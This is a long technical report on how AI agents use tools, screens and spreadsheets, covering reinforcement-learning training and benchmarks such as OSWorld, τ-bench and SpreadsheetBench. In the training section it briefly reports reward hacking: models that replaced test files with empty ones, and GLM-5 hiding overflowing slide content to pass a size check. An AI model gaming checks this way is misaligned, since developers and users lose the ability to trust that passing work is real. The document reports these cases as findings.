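As tools became easier to connect, long lists of tool descriptions became a problem. Toolathlon, a test of office and online work described in Anthropic's Opus 4.8 system card, offers 604 tools from 32 applications. If each description took 200 tokens, the list would use about 120,000 tokens before the user had asked for anything. The developer pays for those tokens, and the model has to find the right tool among hundreds of similar ones.

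Tool search handles this by leaving most descriptions out of the context window. The model starts with a search function and perhaps a few everyday tools. When it needs to send an invoice, for example, it searches for a suitable tool, and the harness adds only the matching descriptions. By 2026 this was a standard feature, and Microsoft lists it among those available for Claude Opus 4.8 on its cloud service. Tool search works like ToolLLM's retrieval, except that the model writes the query and can try another if the first fails. It still won't find a useful function whose author described it badly.

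Tool results also fill the context window, including data the model only needs to pass to another tool. Suppose an agent must find the ten customers with the largest unpaid bills, and the billing system returns one customer at a time. With 500 customers, the model would make 500 calls and read 500 records.

The model can instead write a short program that makes the calls, sorts the results and prints ten lines. Anthropic calls this programmatic tool calling and used it in most of its 2026 search tests. Only the ten lines enter the context window, and Python sorts the records exactly. But the model doesn't see the other 490 records. If some bills are in euros and others in dollars, a model reading them one by one might notice, while the program would sort the bare numbers and print a plausible list.

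### Learning from whole tasks

Early training methods for function calling taught models to make single calls. *How LLMs are trained for function calling* describes how NexusRaven, an open model from 2023, was trained. Its developers took functions from existing code and had a language model write a description of each, along with a request that would need it. They added similar functions as wrong options and trained NexusRaven to pick the right one. Meta outlined a similar method for Llama 3. Such examples teach a model to format a call and choose a tool, but not what to do when the third call of a task returns an empty list.

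For that, developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the more successful attempts likelier. The model works in a sandbox with real files and programs, and when it stops, a checking program inspects the result and gives a reward, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. A common family of methods compares several attempts at the same task:

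```
advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group
```

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. The successful attempts get an advantage of 0.75, and training makes their steps more likely. The failed ones get −0.25, and their steps become less likely. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard for it. TMax, a 2026 open project that Lambert worked on, generated about 14,600 practice environments with this in mind, ranging from single commands to workflows of 30 to 60 steps.

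Lambert reproduces NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The model scored 14.3% after training on examples and 31.0% after reinforcement learning. A further stage, which combined the skills of several specialised models, raised the score to 44.4%.

Part of a gain like this may come from learning a particular harness. In another NVIDIA experiment, a model trained on coding tasks through the Codex harness, which was unfamiliar to it, improved from 3.8% to 26.4%. When trained with the same method and tasks through a harness it already handled well, it improved from 34.6% to 35.2%. For this reason, developers of open models now vary the harness during training.

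A single reward at the end also gives little guidance, because an attempt can run to between 100,000 and a million tokens and the reward does not show which of its calls was the mistake. Worse, training strengthens whatever satisfies the checking program, even when the work is bad. Lambert reports that TMax's models sometimes replaced the test files with ones that did nothing, and that GLM-5, a Chinese model learning to make slides, hid the overflowing part of a slide so that it measured the right size.

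### Tools in the middle of reasoning

Reinforcement learning also produced reasoning models, which reason at length before they answer. The first mostly did so without tools. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, which could search the web, run Python or crop an image partway through their reasoning, then use the result as they continued. From May 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models could also call tools while reasoning. Lambert calls o3's approach the ReAct idea scaled up with reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this training to teach the model to decide when a tool call was worth making.

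Such a model can use a tool to test a guess before committing to it. For example, it can try a doubtful formula on a small case in Python and change its approach if the formula fails. To cut costs, many systems keep the model's reasoning between tool calls but delete it once the model has answered. When the user asks a follow-up question, the model may no longer have its reasons for relying on one source over another.

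Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions, some with images, is one measure of what tools add. The questions were written to be hard for experts and not quick to answer by searching. OpenAI and Anthropic have run their models on it with and without tools. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 adds results from July 2026, and newer models have appeared since.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points |
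|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 52.1% | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 43.1% | 57.2% | 14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.4 |

For Opus 4.8 the gain amounts to about 200 more correct answers, far too many to be chance. Anthropic capped both versions at a million tokens per question, so a larger token budget does not explain the gain. Without tools, Opus 4.8 got 50.2% of the questions wrong, and tools cut that by 8.1 points, or about a sixth. A better model can help almost as much, since Opus 5 without tools came within two points of Opus 4.8 with them.

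Anthropic allowed web search, page retrieval and code together, so the totals don't show whether the gain came from looking up facts, exact calculation or both. The gain is also a net figure, which hides any questions that a model got right on its own but wrong after reading a misleading page. The exam's questions and answers have circulated online, so a model with web search might find the solutions there. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had another model read the transcripts, and marked an answer wrong if the model had looked it up. These checks make the gain more credible but can't rule out every leak.

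Comparing gains across companies is riskier because each company used its own harness. The figures also do not carry over to other work. The exam was meant to exclude questions that a quick search could answer, which are the ones where tools help most, and none of its questions requires a model to change a file.

### The same task, several times

An average score also doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. The software company Sierra published τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench") in 2024 to measure this. The agent works in customer service for a shop or an airline, where it must follow a written policy and can use tools to look up and change orders. A second language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the test software compares the database with the state it should be in.

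This end-state check is reliable only if the expected state is correct. *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (dave.engineer, 2025) quotes a case from Anthropic in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy ticket. The test expected a refusal because the airline doesn't allow such changes, but Claude Opus 4.5 found that the rules permitted it to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flight.

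τ-bench's measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task. It differs from the older pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*:

```
pass^k = average over all tasks of   C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)
```

*C(a, b)* is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction is therefore the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* were all successes. If an agent succeeds on 6 of 8 attempts and *k* is 4, the result is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%. Raising 6/8 to the fourth power would give 32%, and that shortcut overestimates consistency on average.

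Two agents with the same average can have very different values of pass^k. Suppose that every task succeeds 60% of the time for one agent, while the other always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 20% of the time on the rest:

| Agent | Average | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 13% | 97% |
| 100% on half, 20% on half | 60% | 50% | 80% |

The second agent is easier to work with because its users can learn which jobs to give it. The first scores higher on pass@4, but that only helps users who can tell which of the four attempts worked.

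GPT-4o, a leading model when τ-bench appeared, completed fewer than half of its tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Toolathlon's results from 2026 look more like those of the second agent in the table. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 59.9% over three attempts at each of 108 tasks. If every task had had the same chance of success, its pass^3 would have been about 21%, but it was 48.1%. The published rates imply that it succeeded every time on 52 tasks, once or twice on 21, and never on 35. Flaws in the tasks may explain many of those 35, because Anthropic found that roughly a quarter of the benchmark's tasks can't be satisfied as published.

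The older Opus 4.7 had a slightly lower average of 59.3% but a higher pass^3 of 52.8%, meaning it completed five more tasks correctly on every attempt. This is weak evidence that the newer model is less consistent, because there were so few tasks and attempts.

Even a score close to 100% doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds when it repeats a task. GPT-5.5 scored 98.0% on the telecom part of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. If it had a 98% chance of success on every task, its chance of succeeding in all eight of eight attempts at the same task (pass^8) would be only 85%. If it always failed a few tasks and always completed the rest, pass^8 would be 98%.

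## 2023 to 2026: operating browsers and desktops through the screen

A connector offers only the functions someone has built into it, and most software has no complete programming interface. An accounting package may let other programs read invoices but not approve them. A program's menus and buttons usually cover far more, because people use them for everything they do with it. Computer use lets a model use these controls without any help from the software's makers.

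### One cycle of computer use

Computer use runs in the same loop as other tool use. The calls are mouse and keyboard actions, and the return is a new view of the screen. Xie, Zhang and colleagues, in *OSWORLD* (2024), built what became the best-known test of desktop work, and its list of actions is typical:

```
click(x, y)            click at a position on the screen
write('text')          type at the cursor
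hotkey('ctrl', 'c')    press keys together
scroll(200)            scroll up
dragTo(x, y)           drag to a position
WAIT, DONE, FAIL       wait, finish, or declare the task impossible
```

Suppose a user wants an open spreadsheet saved as a plain-text table. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the request and a record of recent steps. The model picks the File menu as the next element to click, estimates its position and writes `click(42, 38)`, for a point 42 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 38 from the top. The harness clicks there and takes another screenshot. If the File menu is open, the model looks for "Save As" and the cycle repeats. If the click opened the Edit menu instead, the new screenshot shows the mistake, and the model can close the menu and try again.

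A function call normally returns a result or an error message, but after a click the model gets only a screenshot, from which it has to work out whether the program saved the file.

### The picture and the structure behind it

A screenshot is a grid of coloured dots. Nothing in it marks a blue rectangle as a button. But most operating systems also keep an accessibility tree, a structured list of the windows, buttons and text fields on the screen, which exists mainly so that screen readers can describe a program to blind users. Web pages have a similar underlying structure. An entry might look like this:

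```
button   name="Save"   position=(1180, 640)   size=(80, 32)
```

A model that reads this entry can calculate the middle of the button, (1220, 656), without finding it in the picture.

The tree and the picture often differ. The tree can include items that nobody can see or click because their menu is closed. If a developer left an icon unnamed, the tree lists it only as "button". A drawing with a hundred shapes may appear in the tree as one element. If a cookie notice covers a button, the tree may still list the button, but a click at its coordinates will land on the notice.

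Accessibility trees can also be very large. Xie and colleagues found that the lowest-level elements alone could take up tens of thousands of tokens. In *OSWorld-Human*, Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025) found that generating a tree took between 3 and 26 seconds. They also tried one task per application with and without the tree. Adding it to the screenshots cut the number of steps from 49 to 17 in the image editor GIMP, but raised it from 21 to the limit of 50 in the word processor LibreOffice Writer. The tree clearly doesn't always help, though one task per application is too few to show which applications benefit.

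Set-of-Mark is a compromise in which software draws numbered boxes around the elements in the screenshot and the model answers with a number. In the 2024 tests it raised GPT-4V's success rate from 5.3% to 11.8% but did not improve GPT-4o's. Xie and colleagues suspected that desktop screens have too many elements, since every cell in a spreadsheet can get a box. Some actions also need a position that no box marks, such as dragging a shape to an empty part of a slide.

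### Finding the right spot

Grounding is researchers' term for converting a description such as "the Save button" into a pair of screen coordinates. It is hardest in professional software, which packs many small icons into a large screen. On a 4K screen, which is 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, a 24-by-24-pixel icon covers 0.007% of the area. If the harness shrinks the screenshot to 1,280 by 720 to save tokens, the icon is only 8 pixels wide. A model that misses the icon's centre by 5 pixels to one side in the smaller image misses by 15 on the real screen, which is outside the icon.

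ScreenSpot-Pro measures this skill. Each item has an instruction, a screenshot and a box around the correct target, and the model must give a point inside the box. The test covers 23 expert applications on three operating systems, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). The *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025) paper lists programming tools, creative software, engineering design and scientific analysis among the main types.

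In October 2025, *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) reported that a small model trained to narrow its focus to part of the screen scored 52.8%, ahead of other models of its size. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra, 87.3% for Claude Fable 5 and 76.9% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

At 92.7% accuracy per click, an agent that never checked the result would get ten clicks in a row right only 47% of the time. If it noticed every miss and could retry once with the same odds, the figure would rise to 95%. That is optimistic, since a model that mistakes one icon for another may well do it again, but it shows how much an agent's reliability depends on reading the next screenshot. ScreenSpot-Pro doesn't test whether a model notices its misses. It also doesn't test the choice of what to click, because the instruction already describes the target.

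### From recorded clicks to working desktops

WebGPT navigated a text-only browser in 2021 but couldn't fill in forms. Mind2Web, from 2023, collected 2,350 tasks on real websites, with recordings of people doing them. Tests built on recordings are easy to run because they don't need a live website. But Xie and colleagues point out that these tests rest on the assumption that each task has one solution. For example, an agent that finds a jacket through the search box gets no credit if the person in the recording used the menu.

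WebArena, from the same year, replaced the recordings with working websites that testers could reset. It has 812 tasks made from 241 templates, and a checker evaluates the result of each task. When Xie and colleagues gave students 100 of these tasks, the students completed 88% of them, typically taking about 35 seconds per task.

OSWorld extended this approach to a whole computer in April 2024. Its 369 tasks run on Ubuntu Linux in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can return to a saved state after each attempt. They involve a browser, office programs, an email client, an image editor and similar software, and 101 need more than one application. Most came from tutorials and questions on forums. Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because the feature doesn't exist, and the agent passes if it recognises this.

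After each task, a checker inspects the computer's final state. If the task is to remove any cookies that Amazon has saved, the checker looks for entries from amazon.com in the browser's cookie store. Writing these checks was most of the work on the benchmark, which took nine computer science students about 1,800 hours.

Other students, who had basic computer skills but had not used the software before, completed 72.4% of the tasks in a median time of 112 seconds. The best agent, GPT-4 reading the accessibility tree as text without screenshots, completed 12.2%. No agent that relied only on screenshots reached 6%. The students did about equally well in every type of program, while GPT-4 completed about a quarter of the tasks in everyday applications and under 4% of those in office software.

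Minor changes to the screen also made these agents fail more often. Xie and colleagues tested an agent on 28 tasks that it had completed about half the time. When they moved the window, shrank it or opened irrelevant programs over it, the success rate fell to between 15% and 37%, depending on the change.

### Products

Anthropic released computer use for Claude as a beta in October 2024. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld that year, according to GReverse's *How Claude's Computer Use Accuracy Soared from 15% to 72.5%* (2026). OpenAI followed in January 2025 with Operator, which combined GPT-4o's ability to read images with reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, lists Operator at 32.6% with a 50-step limit and mentions 38.1% under a different limit.

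Companies then built agents into browsers. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas that October. An agent in the user's own browser can work on sites where the user is already logged in, which is convenient but exposes those accounts to hostile web pages. Other products run the agent on a separate computer. Muse, the personal agent that Meta announced in September 2026, runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026).

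Forlini wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (September 2026) that having AI models operate a computer was not yet a mainstream way to use one.

### Repairing the test

By mid-2025 the OSWorld benchmark itself needed fixes. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), by XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark, describes how about ten people spent two months resolving more than 300 reported issues. The group had already spent over 400 hours checking the tasks before release.

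Many faults came from the live web. Sites had changed their layout, blocked automated visitors or demanded proof that the visitor was human. One task required a data file that the speed-testing site no longer offered. Other faults were in the instructions or checkers. One task was to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. It was reasonable either to double-space the empty line between them or to leave it alone, and the checker should have accepted both. Changing the background of a code editor counted as impossible until agents did it with an extension the task's writers hadn't considered.

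The team mostly changed the checkers and left the tasks alone, so that old and new scores would stay roughly comparable. It also reran the leading agents itself under common settings. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces these official results. The table follows systems that worked only through the screen, without code or an accessibility tree:

| Date of result | Model | Step limit | Tasks completed |
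|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI computer-use-preview | 50 | 31.3% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 72.1% |
| April 2026 | Holo3-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 86.0% |

In December 2025, a system that could also run code and chose among ten attempts at each task beat the students' 72.4%. Models that used only the screen passed that score in the official results in April 2026. One of them, Holo3, is a specialised model with only 35 billion parameters, so operating a screen no longer requires one of the largest models.

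Newer results on this test have hardly moved the top score. Steel.dev lists 86.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026 and 82.0% for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a model with downloadable weights, in September. The leading companies have since turned to OSWorld 2.0, a harder test whose tasks take people hours, and its update, OSWorld 2.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the model a partial score of 89.3% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.1 in November 2026, ahead of 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. A partial score is the average share of checkpoints met, so it can't be compared with the scores in the table above.

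### What 86% means

The human score of 72% is a weak measure of what people can do. It comes from students using unfamiliar programs on the tasks as they were before the repairs, and nobody has published a new human score for the repaired version. Abhyankar and colleagues provide a better idea. Two graduate students worked out a correct sequence of actions for each of the 369 tasks and carried them out, and the checker passed every one. They could consult the original tutorials and the expected results, so this isn't a fair score either, but it suggests that the upper limit for people is well above 72%.

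A high score doesn't always reflect skill with a mouse. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed every task and judged that about 15% need only a terminal, the text window in which users type commands, and that in a further 30% a script can replace much of the clicking. In one task, the agent must fill each blank cell in a block of 120 with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but a few lines of Python produce the same file, and only the file is checked. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install spreadsheet software for Python when its harness had not supplied any.

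*Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) tested Codex and Claude Code, two coding agents that work from the command line, on the OSWorld tasks in May 2026. Neither had special provision for controlling the screen. Codex with GPT-5.5 completed 54.0% of the tasks and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 completed 49.9%. An audit of the results raised the scores to 71.8% and 68.5%. The same two models did better through the screen, scoring about 78%, but the audited results show that agents that hardly used the screen could complete most of this screen-use benchmark.

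Epoch AI also found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, which can raise a score as well as lower it. The checker for a request to zoom out "a little bit" passed any reduction, including one that made the sheet unreadable. Many other instructions were ambiguous. Epoch AI's two reviewers could not agree on whether a request to align a text box meant the box or the text inside it. The OSWorld team has continued to edit the tasks, so these percentages may no longer be exact. With this many faults, the difference between 86% and 90% is weak evidence of which model would be the better assistant.

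Scores also depend on the harness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% in the official run and, according to Steel.dev, 78.5% after Anthropic revised the harness, repairing the zoom tool and changing the limit on tokens per turn. The difference is about 23 of the 361 tasks that most testers use.

Agents rank differently on tasks written by users than on the OSWorld-Verified benchmark. For *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 1,058 users set up a virtual computer, write a task and watch two anonymous agents attempt it side by side. The users said which agent was better and whether each had succeeded. After filtering, 2,201 votes on 12 agents remained. The two best agents, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got about 52% of the tasks right. CoAct-1, which could also write code, had led OSWorld-Verified in August 2025 with 60.8%, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, but it came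 fifth with real users and got 41.8% right.

CoAct-1 took part in only 110 votes, and users can overlook mistakes that an end-state check would catch. Still, the reversal is large, and Wang and colleagues found a plausible cause in the recordings, where agents with extra tools often picked the wrong tool or used it badly. All 12 agents used models from 2025 or earlier, but success on a fixed set of tasks will probably continue to overstate how well an agent does on whatever people ask.

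### Twelve minutes to change the line spacing

Early agents were also slow. Abhyankar and colleagues describe one that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which a person can do in under 30 seconds. They ran Agent S2, a leading open-source agent, on 37 OSWorld tasks and timed every part of the process.

Clicking and taking screenshots accounted for only about 2% to 5% of the time. Between 75% and 94% went on calls to a large model, which planned each step and then reviewed whether it had worked. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, because every call included the history of all the steps before it. If each step adds the same amount to the history and nothing trims it, the total reading for *n* steps grows as:

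```
1 + 2 + 3 + … + n = n(n + 1) ÷ 2
```

Fifty steps require 1,275 units of reading and twenty-five require 325, so halving the number of steps removes about three quarters of the reading.

This is why the human sequences in OSWorld-Human are useful. They give the number of actions each task needs, and Abhyankar and colleagues used them to score 16 agents on efficiency as well as success:

```
efficiency score = average over all tasks of   r × (steps needed ÷ steps taken)

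r = 1 if the agent completed the task, 0 if it failed
```

Under a measure that penalizes extra steps, an agent that completes a six-step task in twelve steps gets half a point. Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 completed 41.4% of the tasks but scored 28.2% on this measure. UI-TARS-1.5 completed slightly more, 42.5%, but scored 23.7% because it took more unnecessary steps. The leading agents used 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary.

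Abhyankar and colleagues also counted how many actions an agent could send together. An agent can click a cell, type a formula and fill the column below without taking new screenshots in between, because all three actions rely on the same view of the screen. Grouping actions this way reduces the average spreadsheet task from 13.6 steps to 5.9. Agent S2 scored 17.4% against this stricter standard. By 2026 developers seem to have taken up the idea, since Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists the approach of its leading entries as "batch tool". However, if the first click in a group misses, the agent types the formula into the wrong cell before it sees the mistake.

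The newest agents are much faster than their predecessors. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Skilled people take a median of about 1.6 hours per task, according to Epoch AI. On Mind2Web, the new model with an updated harness finished tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

These figures support a more modest claim than the "superhuman speed" that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described to reporters. Astra met 72.6% of the checkpoints in its 40 minutes, so a person would often have had to finish or correct the work. The 2025 and 2026 timings come from different tasks, so they can't be used to calculate a speed-up. But an agent in 2025 could take many times longer than a person on a trivial edit, and by late 2026 slowness was no longer the obvious reason to do a long job by hand.

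### Finding hard facts

OSWorld tasks are mostly short, with a median of six actions, and it is usually clear where the agent should look. In web research, by contrast, the agent may have to read dozens of pages before it finds a useful one. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, tests this kind of search with questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. According to the benchmark tracker gentic.news, it has 1,266 questions.

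A question in this style might ask for the footballer who was born in a village with a windmill, played for exactly three clubs and later opened a bakery. Each clue alone matches hundreds of people, and no page is likely to contain all three. An agent has to start from the rarest clue, collect candidates and rule them out one by one. Once it has a name, checking the three clues takes a few minutes.

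BrowseComp tests persistence and the ability to drop a bad line of search. An agent can do the tasks without a mouse, by sending queries to a search function and reading the pages as text, so a good score is little evidence that it can use a booking form.

OpenAI's September 2026 figures are 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. Astra's lead over Opus 5 is about nine questions, too few to show which is better at research. A known short answer is also unusually easy to grade, so the score doesn't show whether the same agent would write an accurate ten-page report, where a reader would have to check every claim.

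### Choosing between screen, code and function calls

When an application offers an action as a function, calling that function is usually the best choice. A calendar event takes one call with an exact date, while creating it through the screen might take eight clicks, any of which could select the wrong day. Code is better for large or exact jobs, such as renaming 400 files or filling those 120 cells, because a script handles every item the same way. The screen is the fallback when neither is available, and it is also the way to check that a finished slide looks right.

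Many jobs need more than one of these methods. An agent preparing an expense claim could fetch the card transactions with a function call, match them to receipts with a script, then use the screen to enter the total in a company portal that has no programming interface.

The OSWorld results favour combining code with screen control, though less strongly than they first appear to. In Yutori's copy of the official results, the top system in early August 2026 scored 90.2% using both, but it also had a different design from the screen-only models below it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 allows a closer comparison. It scored 72.1% through the screen and 81.5% inside Pointer Agent, a harness that also let it run code. Much of that gain may have come from better engineering in general, since Anthropic's revised harness had already brought the same model to 78.5% without code.

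More routes also give an agent more ways to go wrong. CoAct-1's results with real users show that an agent benefits from its tools only if it chooses well among them. The routes can also interfere with each other. If a script changes a spreadsheet file while the spreadsheet program has it open, the window still shows the old numbers. An agent that then presses "Save" in that window can overwrite its correct work with the earlier version, so it needs to reload the file before going back to the screen.

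## 2024 to 2026: spreadsheets

A cell in a spreadsheet file, or workbook, holds either a typed value or a formula, and the file normally stores each formula's last calculated result with it. The file also stores formats, which can carry meaning, for instance when an accountant colours every assumption blue. A workbook has one or more sheets, and a formula on one sheet can take its inputs from another, as `=Costs!B6*1.2` does. Changing one cell can therefore change hundreds of others on sheets that are not in view.

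### What a model sees of a workbook

The harness has to turn the grid into text or images before a model can read it. If it passes on only the displayed values, the model gets no formulas and may match headings to the wrong columns. The harness in *SheetBrain* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) labels each cell with its position, such as B6, and marks merged cells. The model can also look up a cell's formula, colour or font.

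Large sheets don't fit in a model's context window. At five tokens per cell, 20,000 rows of ten columns would take a million tokens. SheetBrain limits its opening preview to 10,000 tokens and lets the model write Python that works on the whole sheet. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, correctly answered one of 20 questions about large sheets on its own and 11 with SheetBrain. When Wang and colleagues replaced SheetBrain's code with ordinary function calls, accuracy on their test questions fell from 79.1% to 65.1%.

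A preview can miss a second table further down the sheet or a total in the last row. *Towards Robust Real-World Spreadsheet Understanding with Multi-Agent Multi-Format Reasoning* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes SpreadsheetAgent, which reads a workbook one region at a time, using images as well as text. It checks its outline of the workbook's structure before starting the task.

### Writing a formula and calculating it

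Agents commonly edit workbooks with openpyxl, a Python library that opens the file, changes cells and saves it. They can also work through the screen or through an add-in, a small program inside Excel or Google Sheets that passes the model's calls to the workbook the user has open.

These routes differ in whether anything calculates the formulas. Excel has a calculation engine, which works out which cells depend on which others and computes them in that order. Sigurðarson (2026) points out in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* that openpyxl has no such engine. If an agent uses openpyxl to write `=SUM(B2:B5)` and then reads the cell's value, it gets nothing until another program has calculated the file. Until then, the agent can't see that a formula divides by zero or gives a total ten times too large.

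One of Sigurðarson's examples comes from a user who asked why a counter in cell B323 showed "000" and why Excel warned of a circular reference. The formula was:

```
=IF(A323="E","",MAX(B$7:B377)+1)
```

The formula in B323 used the range B7 to B377, which includes B323, so the cell depended on itself. The zeros came from the cell's number format and were unrelated to this circular reference. The agent changed the range to end at B322, had the engine calculate the corrected formula and confirmed that it gave a value.

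Many harnesses use LibreOffice, a free office suite, as the engine. GRID, Sigurðarson's company, reported in November 2026 that LibreOffice matched Excel in 87.4% of more than 100,000 test cases. GRID sells a competing engine and built the test from unusual cases, so the figure is a poor guide to how LibreOffice handles a sheet of simple sums. Some harnesses also save the workbook through LibreOffice, which is more worrying because it can damage what-if tables, which show, for example, how a share price changes with the growth rate. Excel then offers to repair the file and replaces the table's formulas with fixed numbers, which stay correct only until someone changes an input.

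### A formula and a typed number

Suppose cells B2 to B5 hold 310, 290, 340 and 300, and a user asks two agents to put the total in B6. One writes a formula, while the other adds the numbers in Python and types the answer.

| | First agent's B6: `=SUM(B2:B5)` | Second agent's B6: `1240` |
|---|---|---|
| B3 is 290 | 1240 | 1240 |
| B3 becomes 390 | 1340 | 1240 |

Both sheets look right when the agents deliver them, but the second goes wrong without an error message when someone corrects B3. Checking the displayed values misses this kind of mistake because it tests the workbook with only one set of inputs, and formulas have to work for any inputs the user might enter later.

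Changing an input and recalculating exposes the typed number, but one change may not expose every error of this kind. The formula `=SUM(B2:B4)+300` also gives 1240, and it correctly gives 1340 when B3 becomes 390. Its total is wrong only when B5 changes. To find the fault, a reviewer has to read the formula or vary every input.

*MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds of error in agents' financial workbooks. In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows, Claude had calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them in as numbers. The results were correct, but nobody could trace how Claude had reached them or rerun the simulation with different assumptions. In another workbook, a formula meant to add up four quarters covered the wrong ones, but the quarterly figures were so close together that the answer still matched the expected one.

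### Forum questions, from 24% to about 90%

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected 912 questions from Excel forums, where people had asked for help with their own files. More than a third of the files had several tables on one sheet, and many had missing or nested headings. Models from 2024 scored between 0.05% and 23.65%.

For most questions, the researchers made two more copies of the file with different data, and a model's program had to give the right answer on all three. This catches programs that work only on the original numbers, but not the second agent's mistake. The program runs again on each copy, so one that adds up the cells and writes the total as a plain number would pass, writing 1240 in one file and 1340 in the next.

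The benchmark's website, which Ma and colleagues maintain, gives a top score of 70.48% on the full set. Most recent results use 400 questions that experts reviewed in late 2025. Sigurðarson reports 91.25% on these for GRID's agent with Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT for Work's *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%* gives a slightly higher score for another commercial product. Models and harnesses have clearly improved a great deal, but part of the rise from 24% comes from the cleaner questions, since the review removed the most ambiguous ones. (It also removed some that were too easy.)

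Small differences between the top scores mean little, because results vary from run to run. GRID ran an agent five times on the same 100 tasks, with the model set to always pick the most likely token, and 12 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. In seven runs of all 400 tasks with Sonnet 5, only 14 tasks failed every time. GPT for Work repeated 11 failed tasks ten times each, and seven of them succeeded at least half the time. It also proposed 21 corrections to the test, and the SpreadsheetBench team accepted four.

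### Whole business workbooks

*SpreadsheetBench 2*, published in June 2026, replaced forum questions with 321 tasks from finance and accounting. The average task involves 11.8 sheets and 593.5 cell changes. Twenty finance professionals spent more than 1,500 hours on the tasks, and two reviewers solved each one independently.

The models worked in a common harness that let them run Python and LibreOffice and view both formulas and values. The table shows the share of tasks completed by four of the eight models in March 2026:

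| Model | Templates (97 tasks) | Financial models (100) | Debugging (100) | Charts (24) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.6% | 34.0% | 12.0% | 62.5% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 33.0% | 8.0% | 45.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.9% | 31.0% | 7.0% | 41.7% | 23.7% |
| GLM-5 | 17.5% | 22.0% | 7.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |

Charts look easiest partly because the standard is lower. A vision model checks each chart against a checklist, and the chart passes if it meets more than 70% of the items. In the other tasks, every cell in the workbook has to be right, including those the agent was not supposed to change.

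That rule explains much of the gap between the completion rates and the share of cells that were right. In the financial models, Opus 4.6 gave the correct value in 89.7% of the cells it had to change, averaged over tasks, yet it completed only 34 of the 100 tasks. The average financial model needs 1,164.5 changes. An agent that got each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, would complete such a task only about 31% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because one wrong growth rate can make every later year wrong. In the 66 workbooks it didn't complete, Opus 4.6 still got about 84% of the cells right on average. Such a workbook may save an analyst hours, but only if the analyst can find the wrong cells.

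In one of the worst cases, Opus 4.6 had to fill gaps in a bank's financial model. It used textbook formulas, such as equity divided by the number of shares, but referenced the wrong rows, and only 4.1% of the cells were correct. An automated review of its failures found that the main causes were inspecting the workbook too little and editing the wrong cells.

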